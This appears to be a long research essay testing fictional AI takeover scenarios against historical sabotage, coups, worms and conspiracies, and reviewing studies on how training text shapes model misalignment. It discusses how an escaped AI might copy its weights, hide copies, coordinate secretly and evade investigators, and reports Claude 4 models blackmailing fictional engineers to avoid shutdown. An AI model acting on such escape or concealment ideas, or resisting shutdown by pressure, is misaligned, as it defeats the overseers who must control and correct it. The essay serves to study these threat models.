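In the historical record, attackers working from a distance have had the most success against infrastructure. Around 2009 and 2010, the computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. Western governments have linked the hackers to Russian military intelligence.

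Both attacks caused physical effects through software, so they match remote sabotage, though the attackers were apparently states with large budgets and intelligence services. Stuxnet is also a useful precedent for suppressing rival AIs, the step that divided respondents in the 2023 poll. For some time the staff at Natanz did not know why their machines were failing, much like the engineers whose training runs Sable corrupts. But the sabotage only slowed the programme. Iran replaced the machines, went on enriching uranium and later installed many more. An AI that slowed its rivals by a few months would have to keep sabotaging them, with a greater chance of exposure each time.

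Neither attacker ended up in control of anything. The Ukrainian companies sent crews to the substations to switch the power back on by hand, which took about six hours, although parts of the system lacked normal remote control for a long time afterwards. The attackers had shown that they could cut power in western Ukraine, but they could not have kept the grid running for their own purposes, which takes fuel, spare parts, repairs and thousands of employees who come to work.

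The scenarios depend on this second ability, keeping infrastructure running. Sable needs working data centres, and eventually robot factories, and a blackout would hurt it more than it would hurt most people. Plotters who were physically present have also struggled to run what they seized. In March 1920 a brigade of some 5,000 soldiers occupied Berlin, the official Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor, and the elected government fled. Workers then went on strike, which stopped the trams and cut off gas, water and electricity. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days, although his troops had not lost a battle.

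The Bolsheviks also faced staff who refused to work for them, but they stayed in power. Most of Petrograd's telephone operators walked out, and officials at the State Bank resisted for about three weeks before the new government got its first money. The Bolsheviks could use armed force against the bank, and their supporters in factories and on the railways kept working. Malaparte's thousand technicians could not have run a country on their own, even if they might have captured a power station.

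Remote disruption of physical infrastructure has historical precedent, but seizing a system remotely and running it against its owners' wishes does not. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this problem because humans cooperate willingly. In the other scenarios, it needs a loyal workforce or enough robots while a strike could still switch it off.

Computers are an exception. Criminals have hijacked large numbers of other people's machines over the internet and kept them working for years, usually without the owners' knowledge. The owners pay for the electricity and repairs because they are still using the machines. This matches holding and running infrastructure remotely, though on a smaller scale than Clippy's billion devices. Computers are also the infrastructure that an escaped AI would need first.

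## Steps without a human match: self-copying, speed and coordination among copies

Criminals already hijack other people's computers, but in AI takeover scenarios the AI also runs copies of itself on them. No human has been able to do that, fit a month of thinking into one night, or lead a conspiracy made up entirely of their own copies. The nearest precedents are programs that spread or traded quickly and human groups that tried to work without a leader.

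### Self-copying

In the scenarios, self-copying means that an AI starts a working copy of itself on a computer outside its developer's control. The copy has the same abilities and, at least at first, the same aims, and it keeps running if somebody switches off the original. That would defeat the usual way of stopping a plot, arresting the person at its centre. For example, when the Portuguese police arrested Alves dos Reis in December 1925, they stopped him from buying the remaining shares in the Bank of Portugal, and he had no copy to continue for him.

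Programs have copied themselves since the early 1970s, when the engineer Ray Tomlinson modified an experimental program called Creeper to leave a copy behind each time it moved to another mainframe. The best-known early case is the worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released on 2 November 1988. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) defines a worm as a program that runs independently, uses its host's resources to maintain itself and "can propagate a complete working version of itself" to other machines. This definition would also fit Gwern's Clippy.

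Morris's worm got into computers by using a debugging command in a mail program, by sending a directory service more characters than it had room for, and by guessing passwords. It tried obvious passwords first, such as the user's surname backwards, and then a list of 432 words. It also checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to fake a positive answer, so he had the worm copy itself one time in seven regardless of the answer.

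That rate was far too high. Copies piled up until the machines slowed to a halt, and people noticed. Estimates of the number of infected computers range from about 2,000 to 6,000. Teams at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the program and circulated fixes for the security holes it used, and Reynolds reports that they and others had cleared it from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. The worm could not lower its copying rate or look for another way in, because Morris had done all the planning before he released it, whereas a copy of an AI would still be able to plan as it spread.

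Recruitment is the closest human equivalent to self-copying. A sect or an underground cell can survive the loss of its leader if enough members share the leader's beliefs, but winning people over is slow and unreliable. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's introductory workshops in the London area in 1979. Roughly nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did had left within two years. New members may also change what the group does. West German police arrested the founders of the Red Army Faction, a far-left terrorist group, in 1972, and their successors spent much of the next five years trying to get them out of prison instead of starting a revolution.

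A copied AI needs no persuading or training. If one copy can do a virologist's work, every copy can, while a human virologist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, using figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that compares the needs of a human-level system with the computing power of the brain. He chose values for a system that arrives around 2036 as a single model. That many copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

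Even if each copy needed a hundred times as much processing as Karnofsky supposed, perhaps because it reasoned at length before every action, the same computers could still run about three million copies. One reader objected that a developer who had spent everything on training would have no money left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that anyone who could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once it had worked.

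The estimate assumes that the AI runs on the computers that trained it, so it applies much less to an AI that has escaped. Performing the 10³⁰ operations of Karnofsky's training run in a year would take about 30 million of the best chips of 2023, running at full capacity. Each such chip performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for at most ten copies on Karnofsky's figures. The 2,000 GPUs that Sable obtains would therefore support at most 20,000 human-level workers, and the 10,000 chips that Clymer's U3 builds up would support at most 100,000, the workforce of a large company rather than a country. An AI that leaves its developer can run far fewer copies until it rents or builds more computers. The AI in *AI 2027* avoids this loss by staying with its developer.

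### Speed

Human plotters already use machines to act faster. The thieves who robbed Binance prepared for five months and then used a script to empty five wallets in four minutes. But no person can plan that fast. In the scenarios, an AI can notice an obstacle, think of a way around it and act before anyone has read the first alert.

The Slammer worm is the standard example of a program that spread too fast for people to respond. It began spreading at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many customers had not installed it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from records of network traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would have become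 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. It actually took about ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable machines, because the copies clogged the network and slowed one another.

Slammer spread quickly because it was simple. The program was 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single packet of data, and it sent that packet to random addresses without waiting for replies. Within an hour, administrators were blocking the packets, which relieved the network but prevented almost no infections, since nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines stopped working, although Slammer did nothing harmful apart from filling networks with copies of itself.

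The worm's author also made two serious mistakes in the code that generated random addresses, so each copy could reach only part of the internet, and no copy could detect or correct this. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm might have spread and then lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would ever have identified. Unlike Slammer, the AIs in the scenarios are very capable of this kind of restraint.

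A language model is far too big to spread like Slammer. The busiest infected machine that Moore and colleagues observed was sending out 26,000 packets a second. A single copy of Sable's eight-terabyte file would take more than a week to arrive over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which was good for 2003. A connection a hundred times faster would cut this to just under two hours, but the copy would still need a data centre to run in. An AI could write a small, fast worm to prepare the way, as Clippy does with its billion devices, but the AI itself would follow much more slowly.

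In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, fast trading programs produced an effect that none of them was designed to produce. At 2:32 p.m., an American mutual fund company started an automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. That raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

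The contracts fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, conclude from records of individual trades that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by selling ahead of slower participants. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing thousands of orders that he meant to cancel. Regulators held him partly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers, which, if correct, would make a human the only participant with anything like a plot.

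Chin uses the Flash Crash as an analogy for gradual loss of control, because the market fell in minutes but trading had shifted to algorithms over years. The crash is at least as useful as evidence about defence. People who reacted within an hour could not contain Slammer, but a five-second pause, designed in advance and triggered by a machine, stopped the slide in 2010. Moore and colleagues also concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. An AI's speed advantage therefore depends on what its opponents have automated, and it would be smallest against another AI.

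Sable, unlike Slammer, is supposed to think quickly as well as act quickly. It reasons in vectors, which are strings of 16,384 numbers. According to a passage quoted by AI in Context, it thinks 100 vectors per second on each of 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours, or about 1.15 trillion vectors in total. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a person who thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day, or about 70 million words a year. If one vector counts as one word, that person would need about 16,400 years to match Sable. The book gives 14,000 years because it rounds the total down to one trillion.

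The sum is correct, but it combines the speed of each GPU with the number of GPUs. A single GPU gets through 6,000 vectors a minute, 30 times the person's 200 words, so it does about a month of human thinking in one night. The thousands of years come from adding up 200,000 GPUs, which is like 200,000 people thinking for a month rather than one person thinking for 16,000 years. Those people could check an enormous list of possible flaws in a computer system by dividing it up, but they would do much worse at a long chain of reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before.

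Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable a fictional training method that makes it perform better the more machines it runs on. The result is meant to resemble "200,000 brains sharing memories" rather than 200,000 people talking. AI in Context left this method out of its video and had Sable run as many separate copies. Unless those copies can divide the work well, their overnight thinking is worth much less than the headline number suggests.

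Sable's speed in a single line of thought is plausible. *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, a blog post about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, reports that the model wrote about 407,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, while building the core of a Windows-like operating system. Over the 38 minutes in the title, that is almost 180 tokens a second, so a model in public use already exceeds Sable's 100 vectors a second, if a token counts for as much as a vector.

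A programmer had asked how many times anyone could compile and start such a system in 38 minutes. The model started it once. It avoided a long series of trials by first checking the most dangerous parts separately, which took seconds. Software is easy to test this way, but there is no equally quick way to find out how a general will react to a bribe.

Waiting limits how fast an AI can complete most steps outside a computer. Suppose a plan needs ten weeks of thinking and ten weeks of waiting for deliveries, cell cultures and officials. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person, as U3 does, cuts the thinking to less than two hours, but the plan still takes ten weeks. The AI can use the wait to prepare for anything that might go wrong or to run other plans. Speed helps most with hacking, trading and answering people's questions before they become suspicious, and least where the plots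 need new weapons or factories.

### Coordination among copies

Conspiracies are fragile because any member can betray the rest. Yevno Azef ran the assassination squad of Russia's Socialist Revolutionary Party in the 1900s and organised the murder of an interior minister while working for the secret police. His comrades ignored warnings about him for years. Plotters protect themselves by meeting in person, testing each other's loyalty and telling nobody more than necessary, but these precautions slow them down.

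The risk of betrayal grows quickly with the size of the group. If each member has a 1 percent chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, a group of 100 has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through the year without an informer. For a group of 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

This calculation might not apply to copies of one AI. Two copies with the same weights and the same input will reach the same decision, apart from the randomness that developers usually add to a model's choice of words. A copy that considers informing must expect every copy in its position to inform too, so it cannot hope to be the only one to collect the reward. The 2023 poll's writer appealed to functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding for everything that reasons the way it does. The writer thought this would solve any problem of cooperation.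 On that view, the thousand separate risks become a single one, and the group again has a 99 percent chance of getting through the year.

The argument applies only to copies in the same position, and copies that do useful work are in different ones. One may have spent a week advising a government, and another may work for the developer with instructions to report anything suspicious. The same weights can produce opposite behaviour in these two copies, because a language model's output depends heavily on the text it is given. The monitoring copy may also have seen good evidence that the plot will fail, when the adviser has not.

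Whether copies of an AI cooperate also depends on their goals. If a system's goal is to increase the number of paperclips in the world, its copies share that goal, and it need not matter to any of them which survives. If its goal is to keep itself running, it competes with its copies for chips. A reader of Karnofsky's essay worried that even a small difference in goals might end cooperation between two very powerful AIs that are not exact copies, if both pursue their goals to the limit. Karnofsky thought this was unclear, but he expected AIs with similar training to resemble each other more than they resemble people.

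In a passage quoted by AI in Context, Sable experiments with versions of itself that are cleverer in one narrow field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". An AI in that position trusts exact copies but worries about improved ones, so it would have to choose between reliable accomplices and more capable ones, much as a dictator does when appointing generals.

Even perfectly loyal copies have to tell each other what they have found out and when to act, and the Magma engineers discover the second copy by reading such messages. The 2023 pollster suggested copying only the boss, hundreds or thousands of times, so that ordinary employees would always have a boss at hand. This would require less communication between copies and is easier to believe than an army of copies, but the human employees could again become informers.

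Identical copies also make the same mistakes. If 101 independent advisers are each right nine times in ten, the majority is almost never wrong, but 101 copies of one such adviser, given the same information, are all wrong one time in ten. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the Morris worm, made a similar point about computers. The worm could infect only certain machines, most of them running Berkeley Unix. He wrote that it would have disabled all 50,000 computers on the network if they had all run that system.

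An organisation of copies would have the same weakness, because a lie that deceived one would probably deceive the others. Investigators can interrogate a captured human conspirator only once before the person knows what they are after, but they could restart a captured copy from the same point thousands of times, tell it a different story each time and see which story made it talk.

Leaderless groups on the internet are the nearest human precedent for coordination among strangers at this scale. In December 2010, people using the name Anonymous overloaded the websites of Visa and MasterCard after the companies cut off payments to WikiLeaks. Most of the participants had never met, and anyone could propose a target. In June 2011, FBI agents found Hector Monsegur, one of the movement's most skilled hackers. He agreed to cooperate almost at once, and his information helped the police arrest several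 others.

The amateur investors who drove up shares in the video-game retailer GameStop in January 2021 discussed their plans on a public forum, where their opponents could read them. On 28 January several brokers stopped customers from buying the shares, and the price collapsed. Online groups can grow quickly and act together, but they have little secrecy and little control over their members. Underground cells have more secrecy and control but stay small. An AI with loyal copies would combine the size of an online movement with the secrecy of a cell, which no human organisation has done.

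### New weapons, rival AIs and self-training

Secretly inventing a decisive weapon has only a partial precedent. In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that expected an apocalyptic war, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed 13 people. The sect's members included trained chemists, and it had its own production plant. But sarin had been invented in the 1930s, and the sect's earlier attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin had killed nobody. States have invented decisive weapons, such as the atomic bomb, which took more than 100,000 workers and the resources of a government. No small group has invented an unknown weapon and used it to take power, as U3's companies do.

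Sabotage can delay a rival's project, as Stuxnet did, but stopping every rival for good is much harder. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945 and could not keep the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949. In the AI scenarios, the rivals are also programs, so anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can start another one.

Sable's first move, using a night of mathematical problems to shape its own later training, has no precedent. Nobody has been able to use an examination to fix what every later version of themselves would want, although people have pretended to accept a re-education programme and rulers have chosen their heirs' tutors. AI in Context's retelling replaces this move with a simpler one, in which Sable adjusts its own weights directly.

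### Taking the unmatched steps out of the plots

Removing these steps is one way to test how much the scenarios depend on them. In the middle column of the table, the AI is a single system that thinks at the speed of a human expert and cannot start copies of itself. In the right-hand column, it keeps its copies and its speed but can use only weapons that already exist.

| Scenario | Without copies and machine speed | Without new weapons |
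|---|---|---|
| Sable | Never leaves Galvanic | Gets money, helpers and a hold on rival projects, but no plague to make the world hand over its GPUs |
| *AI 2027* | One adviser with influence over some officials | Works almost to the end, since the AI already runs the factories |
| Clymer | A saboteur inside one company | Can still start a war, which most people survive |
| Karnofsky | A remote worker with a few allies | Mostly intact, with drones and other existing weapons |
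| Magma story | Ends when engineers switch the model off, about a day after the first hack | Disorder continues while the AI builds robots |
| Gwern | Clippy can steal, but has nowhere to go when its makers notice | Controls a billion devices but has no way to replace people |

All of the plots fail in the middle column. In most of them, the AI fails early because it cannot survive being discovered even once. Human plotters have recovered from discovery by going into hiding, as Lenin did in Finland, but a single system on its developer's computers cannot hide. The plot in *AI 2027* lasts longest because the company wants Agent-5 to stay where it is. Even so, the government would have no reason to hand over its factories and weapons to a lone adviser that worked at human speed.

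Removing new weapons changes the scenarios less. Karnofsky's outline stays almost the same, and *AI 2027* needs a new method only for the killing at the end, when people have already lost control. Both resemble the plan in the 2023 poll, which allowed no new technology. The scenarios with Sable, U3 and Clippy change more, because people have not given these AIs control of anything and they use weapons to make up for it.

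The test is a little unfair because the writers designed these plots around what software can do and had no reason to include a version that would work without those abilities. The test therefore cannot show that every takeover needs copies and speed. People have seized countries without either, but they had bodies, ranks and soldiers. An AI without those or any special advantages would be worse off than almost any plotter in the historical record. Copies and speed partly compensate by giving it more workers, better concealment and a way to survive arrest, but they do not give it a way to threaten an army. In the plots, it uses robots and new weapons for that.

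The Magma story's writer concluded that, for an AI of roughly human ability, copying its weights to another data centre is a crucial step in almost any takeover, and that keeping the weights out of the model's reach could therefore be a very promising defence. A reader replied that an agent might not need its weights, because it could keep its program and notes on an ordinary server and send its questions to commercial models over the internet. Such an agent would be much easier to move than an eight-terabyte file of weights, but every company whose model it used could read its questions and cut it off.

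In *AI 2027*, securing the model weights would do little to stop Agent-5, because OpenBrain itself makes all the copies Agent-5 needs. The takeover depends much more on the copies staying loyal. Any one of them could take evidence to the oversight committee, which was already so divided over Agent-4 that it might have changed its mind. An informer would be a much greater threat to this takeover than to the one in Gwern's story, where Clippy is already out of reach by the time its makers learn of the escape.

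### Ability and skill

The missing precedents may hardly matter. LeCun's objection concerns plans that a model would have to imitate or work out, but copying and speed are properties of software. A file can be copied with a single command, and a program on a fast chip runs fast whether or not anyone has described a plot that uses that speed. If an AI needed only the ability to copy itself, it would not need a historical example.

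An ability is little use to a plotter without good judgement about how to use it. An AI has to decide how many copies to run, where to put them, what each should know and when they should stay quiet. Morris understood networks very well and still chose a disastrous copying rate. Michael Rabin, the computer scientist whose work on randomness had inspired the feature, reportedly said that Morris should have tried it on a simulator first. There is no simulator of comparable quality for a takeover, and an AI that misjudged how many copies administrators would tolerate could expose itself in the same way.

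The Slammer worm is evidence on the other side. Its author also made elementary mistakes and never got to correct them, but the worm still reached nine in ten of the vulnerable machines because it spread so fast that accuracy hardly mattered. Speed and self-copying can make up for poor judgement when the task is to spread before anyone reacts. They help much less when the copies must stay hidden for months while dealing with bankers, officials and each other, which most of the scenarios also require.

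Engineers who run big websites already start, stop and synchronise thousands of copies of a program every day, and they have methods for handling copies that fail or disagree. But they work on their own machines, nobody is hunting for the copies, and the programs have no stake in the outcome. An escaped AI could use the same methods to coordinate its copies, but it would still have to work out how much activity a suspicious data-centre operator will overlook, and when a copy that has learned something new should stop trusting the others.

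## What training text contains about the unmatched steps

Engineers who run thousands of copies of a program have published their methods, and language models have trained on those texts. A model may therefore have read a great deal about self-copying, machine speed and coordination among copies, although no human plotter has had any of these advantages. The sceptic assumes that such reading is of little use without a successful case to imitate. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what kind of text the model has read and what it has done since.

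### Records, descriptions and practice

Training can prepare a model for a step in three ways. The text may include a record of someone taking the step, such as the indictment of a cryptocurrency thief. It may include a description of how the step would go, which an engineer or novelist can write before anyone has tried it. Or the model may practice by attempting the step, or something close to it, and seeing the result. There are no records of people taking the unmatched steps, but there are plenty of descriptions of them and some opportunities for practice.

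| Unmatched step | Record | Description | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself to another computer | Worms, but no person | Manuals for installing and running models, takeover scenarios | Possible on any test server |
| Working at machine speed | Slammer, the Flash Crash | Engineering texts, takeover scenarios | Part of ordinary software work |
| Coordinating secret copies | None | Theory of distributed computing, takeover scenarios | Teams of agents work together, but without anyone hunting them |

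Some of the most useful descriptions come from people who were not thinking about AI. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease asked how generals who communicate only by messenger could agree on a plan if some of them are traitors. They proved that, with unsigned messages, the loyal generals can always agree only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. The generals stood for computers, and the traitors for faulty ones. A group of AI copies would face much the same problem if investigators had captured a few and turned them into informers. The group could use the published solution, though it would not hide the messages from investigators.

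The takeover scenarios describe the plot itself. A model trained on Gwern's story has been trained on a plan for escaping, raising money and spreading across hijacked machines. But Gwern made the plan up, and nobody has tried it against a company that was looking for the escaped program. Untested plans can be wrong, as Morris's was about how fast his worm would copy itself.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much a model learns from description alone. They had models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The models first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter with seven rules, then on worked examples that required only five of those rules. Reading about the other two rules raised compliance with them from 19 to 53 percent in a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26 to 37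 percent in one with 27 billion. Some of the documents demonstrated the two rules, and the gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced those demonstrations with general descriptions.

A description therefore helps, but not reliably. The charter was also an odd set of rules about an invented world, so the models had nothing else to connect it with. A model trained on instructions for starting a program on a rented server has also been trained on thousands of related texts and has probably done similar tasks, so it should need much less help.

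### Does writing about AI change how models behave?

Training text may also affect what a model is inclined to do. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher writing as TurnTrout, warned that a model trained to predict essays about powerful AIs with bad goals might become more likely to adopt such goals. He thought the same material might also make it better at getting around security and monitoring. Something similar happens to Clippy in Gwern's 2022 story.

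*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the first half of this idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. Two of them were also given synthetic papers, news articles and stories, which made up about 1 percent of the text. Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, the model is in Agent-4's position and chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to itself.

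| Training text | Misaligned answers, scenarios covered by the added documents | Misaligned answers, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing ordinary writing about AI lowered the misaligned share of answers, so that writing had made the answers worse. Adding extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the share by only six percentage points, from 45 to 51 percent, and had no effect on scenarios the documents did not cover. A model answering at random would score 50 percent, so neither figure suggests a strong inclination either way. The good examples had a much larger effect than the documents about misbehaving AI.

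Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be helpful assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave 9 percent misaligned answers, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI ended up better than the ordinary one, although the harm lasted in some versions where the researchers added the documents late. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too small to act as agents and that the questions measure inclination, not the ability to act on it.

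The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, accepts in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that the effect occurs in experiments but doubts that it matters much in real systems. It argues that an earlier experiment made the offending documents unusually prominent by adding them in a separate round of training, and that even simple later training removed most of the bad behaviour. The group publishes such documents, so it has an interest in the answer. Tice and colleagues' experiment weakens the first argument because they mixed their documents into the main training text, but it partly supports the second. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner himself says the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical".

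OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports mixed results from training a larger model, the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, on Tice and colleagues' documents. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs and another on 230,000 about bad ones, with about 340 million tokens in each set. Both were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The versions still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, though by less. In most tests of ordinary conversation, they behaved about equally well, and at least as well as a version trained on neither set. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

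*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers think that because the models' safety training had consisted mostly of conversations without tools, they fell back on what their original training text had taught them to expect of AIs, probably through science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement from such training persisted through later training by reward.

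The evidence that science fiction is to blame is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues added good stories but did not retrain a model without the bad ones. This explanation is also convenient for a developer, though they also blame gaps in their own safety training. Their method may have worked partly because of what the documents taught. In another experiment, about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation lowered misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3 percent. OpenAI's test used invented scenarios from an existing dataset, which may have been less effective than documents written about a particular model's character.

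Removing stories about AI would not remove every source of bad examples. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In just 100 of these, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of test conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. The behaviour had therefore passed from human characters to an AI assistant. A model's ordinary training text contains many more examples of human treachery, but they are mixed with everything else people write, and their effect is harder to measure.

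Developers can also use descriptions of bad behaviour to contain it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave only in a specially marked setting. They then trained it to give dangerous advice in that setting. Outside the setting, it gave such advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model not trained on the documents. The method did not work reliably on 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family, so a result at one size is weak evidence about another.

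Most of these experiments concern willingness. They support the idea that an AI could learn the role of a plotter from its training text, as Clippy does, but they do not show that training on text about takeovers makes a model better at carrying one out.

### What models learn from reward

LeCun describes agents that reproduce plans from their training text, but developers now also train agents with reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful ones. The score depends on whether the attempt worked, so training can reinforce a method that no one has ever written about. The model in the Magma story learns to rob banks this way.

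The method needs some successes to learn from. If one attempt in 1,000 works, 10,000 attempts will give about ten successes, but if one in a billion works, they will almost certainly give none. Training text helps because a model that has read about servers and passwords starts with sensible attempts. It can start from a description it has read and improve on it by trial, guided by reward.

Reward can also override what a model has read. In one version of the ship experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on cases where the choice that obeyed the charter also made the most money, then tested them on cases where the two conflicted. Reading about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points in models that learned by imitating examples, but by only 8 points in models that learned by reward without reasoning first. Models that did reason sometimes quoted the charter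 word for word and then chose the profitable ship.

Mathematics provides better evidence that models can go beyond their training text. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of Claude. The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space without stretching distances by more than a fixed factor. The problem is whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has ordinary lengths and angles, must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the single point zero. Claude constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

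The training text is very unlikely to have contained this solution. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar counterexamples decades earlier, but for more general spaces where angles may not be defined. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper arguing that no counterexample existed for Hilbert spaces, so the most prominent recent text on the subject reached the wrong conclusion. Claude probably drew on the older constructions, as a human mathematician would, but it still had to find something nobody had written down.

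Some apparent discoveries by AI were already in the literature. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. A model can easily retrieve a forgotten answer to an obscure question without its users noticing. This is much less likely with a problem as famous as the invariant subspace problem, because specialists would have known of an earlier solution.

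### Checking a proof and checking a plot

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer if it is written in a formal language such as Lean. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how its auditors rebuilt Claude's Lean proof from the published files and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces and not the more general spaces for which the answer was already known.

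Such a check does not require anyone to understand the argument. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted it although no human had read it. (Sable could have proved the hypothesis too, but held back.) People still have to make sure that the program is checking the right claim, since about 38 of 290 formal files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem in the accompanying paper. But a model can learn that one argument fails and try another, and the theorem stays the same between attempts.

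A plotter rarely finds out so clearly whether a step has worked. If an AI rents servers under a false name and nobody complains, the operator may have noticed nothing or may already be talking to the police. A failed attempt also puts the victim on guard, so a plotter with a one in 1,000 chance of success would not get 10,000 attempts.

An AI can learn to beat opponents even when it can't see all the information they have. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus, which had trained by playing copies of itself, beat leading professionals at six-player poker without seeing their cards. But poker has known rules, each hand ends soon, and a player who loses a hand loses only chips. A plot against banks, police and rival AIs has none of these advantages.

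Some steps in a takeover are much more like mathematics than others, because a model can immediately check whether an attempt worked and try again. Breaking into a test server and starting a copy are both like this, so novel proofs are reasonable evidence that a model could find new ways to do them. They are much weaker evidence that it could judge how long 50 hidden copies could keep paying for electricity before someone checked who the customer was.

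### Must a capable agent have a world model?

To make that kind of judgment without repeated trials, an AI would need what LeCun calls a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-stage goals must have learned one. In the paper's version of LeCun's definition, the model gives the probability that a particular action in a particular situation will lead to a particular next situation.

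The proof works by inferring these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a machine works some unknown fraction of the time. A researcher asks an agent to choose between two goals, having the machine work at most 30 times in 100 tries or having it work more than 30 times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. The researcher then raises the dividing line to 40, 50 and so on, and the point where the agent switches shows roughly how often the machine works. If an agent chooses well across all such offers, the probability can be worked out from its choices, whether or not its designers gave it a model.

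The result also limits how wrong the model can be. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* stages, and its success rate falls short of the best possible agent's by no more than a fraction *δ*, the model's error in a probability *P* is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))). For an agent that handles 50 stages with *δ* = 0.1, the maximum error for an event with a 50% chance is about 0.11. At 500 stages, it falls to about 0.03. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model at all.

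The theorem's error bound is weak for rare events, which may decide the outcome of a plot. If an alarm goes off one time in 100, the 50-stage agent's estimate of that probability can be off by as much as 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the alarm as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. The bound falls below 0.01 only when the agent can handle goals of more than 220 stages.

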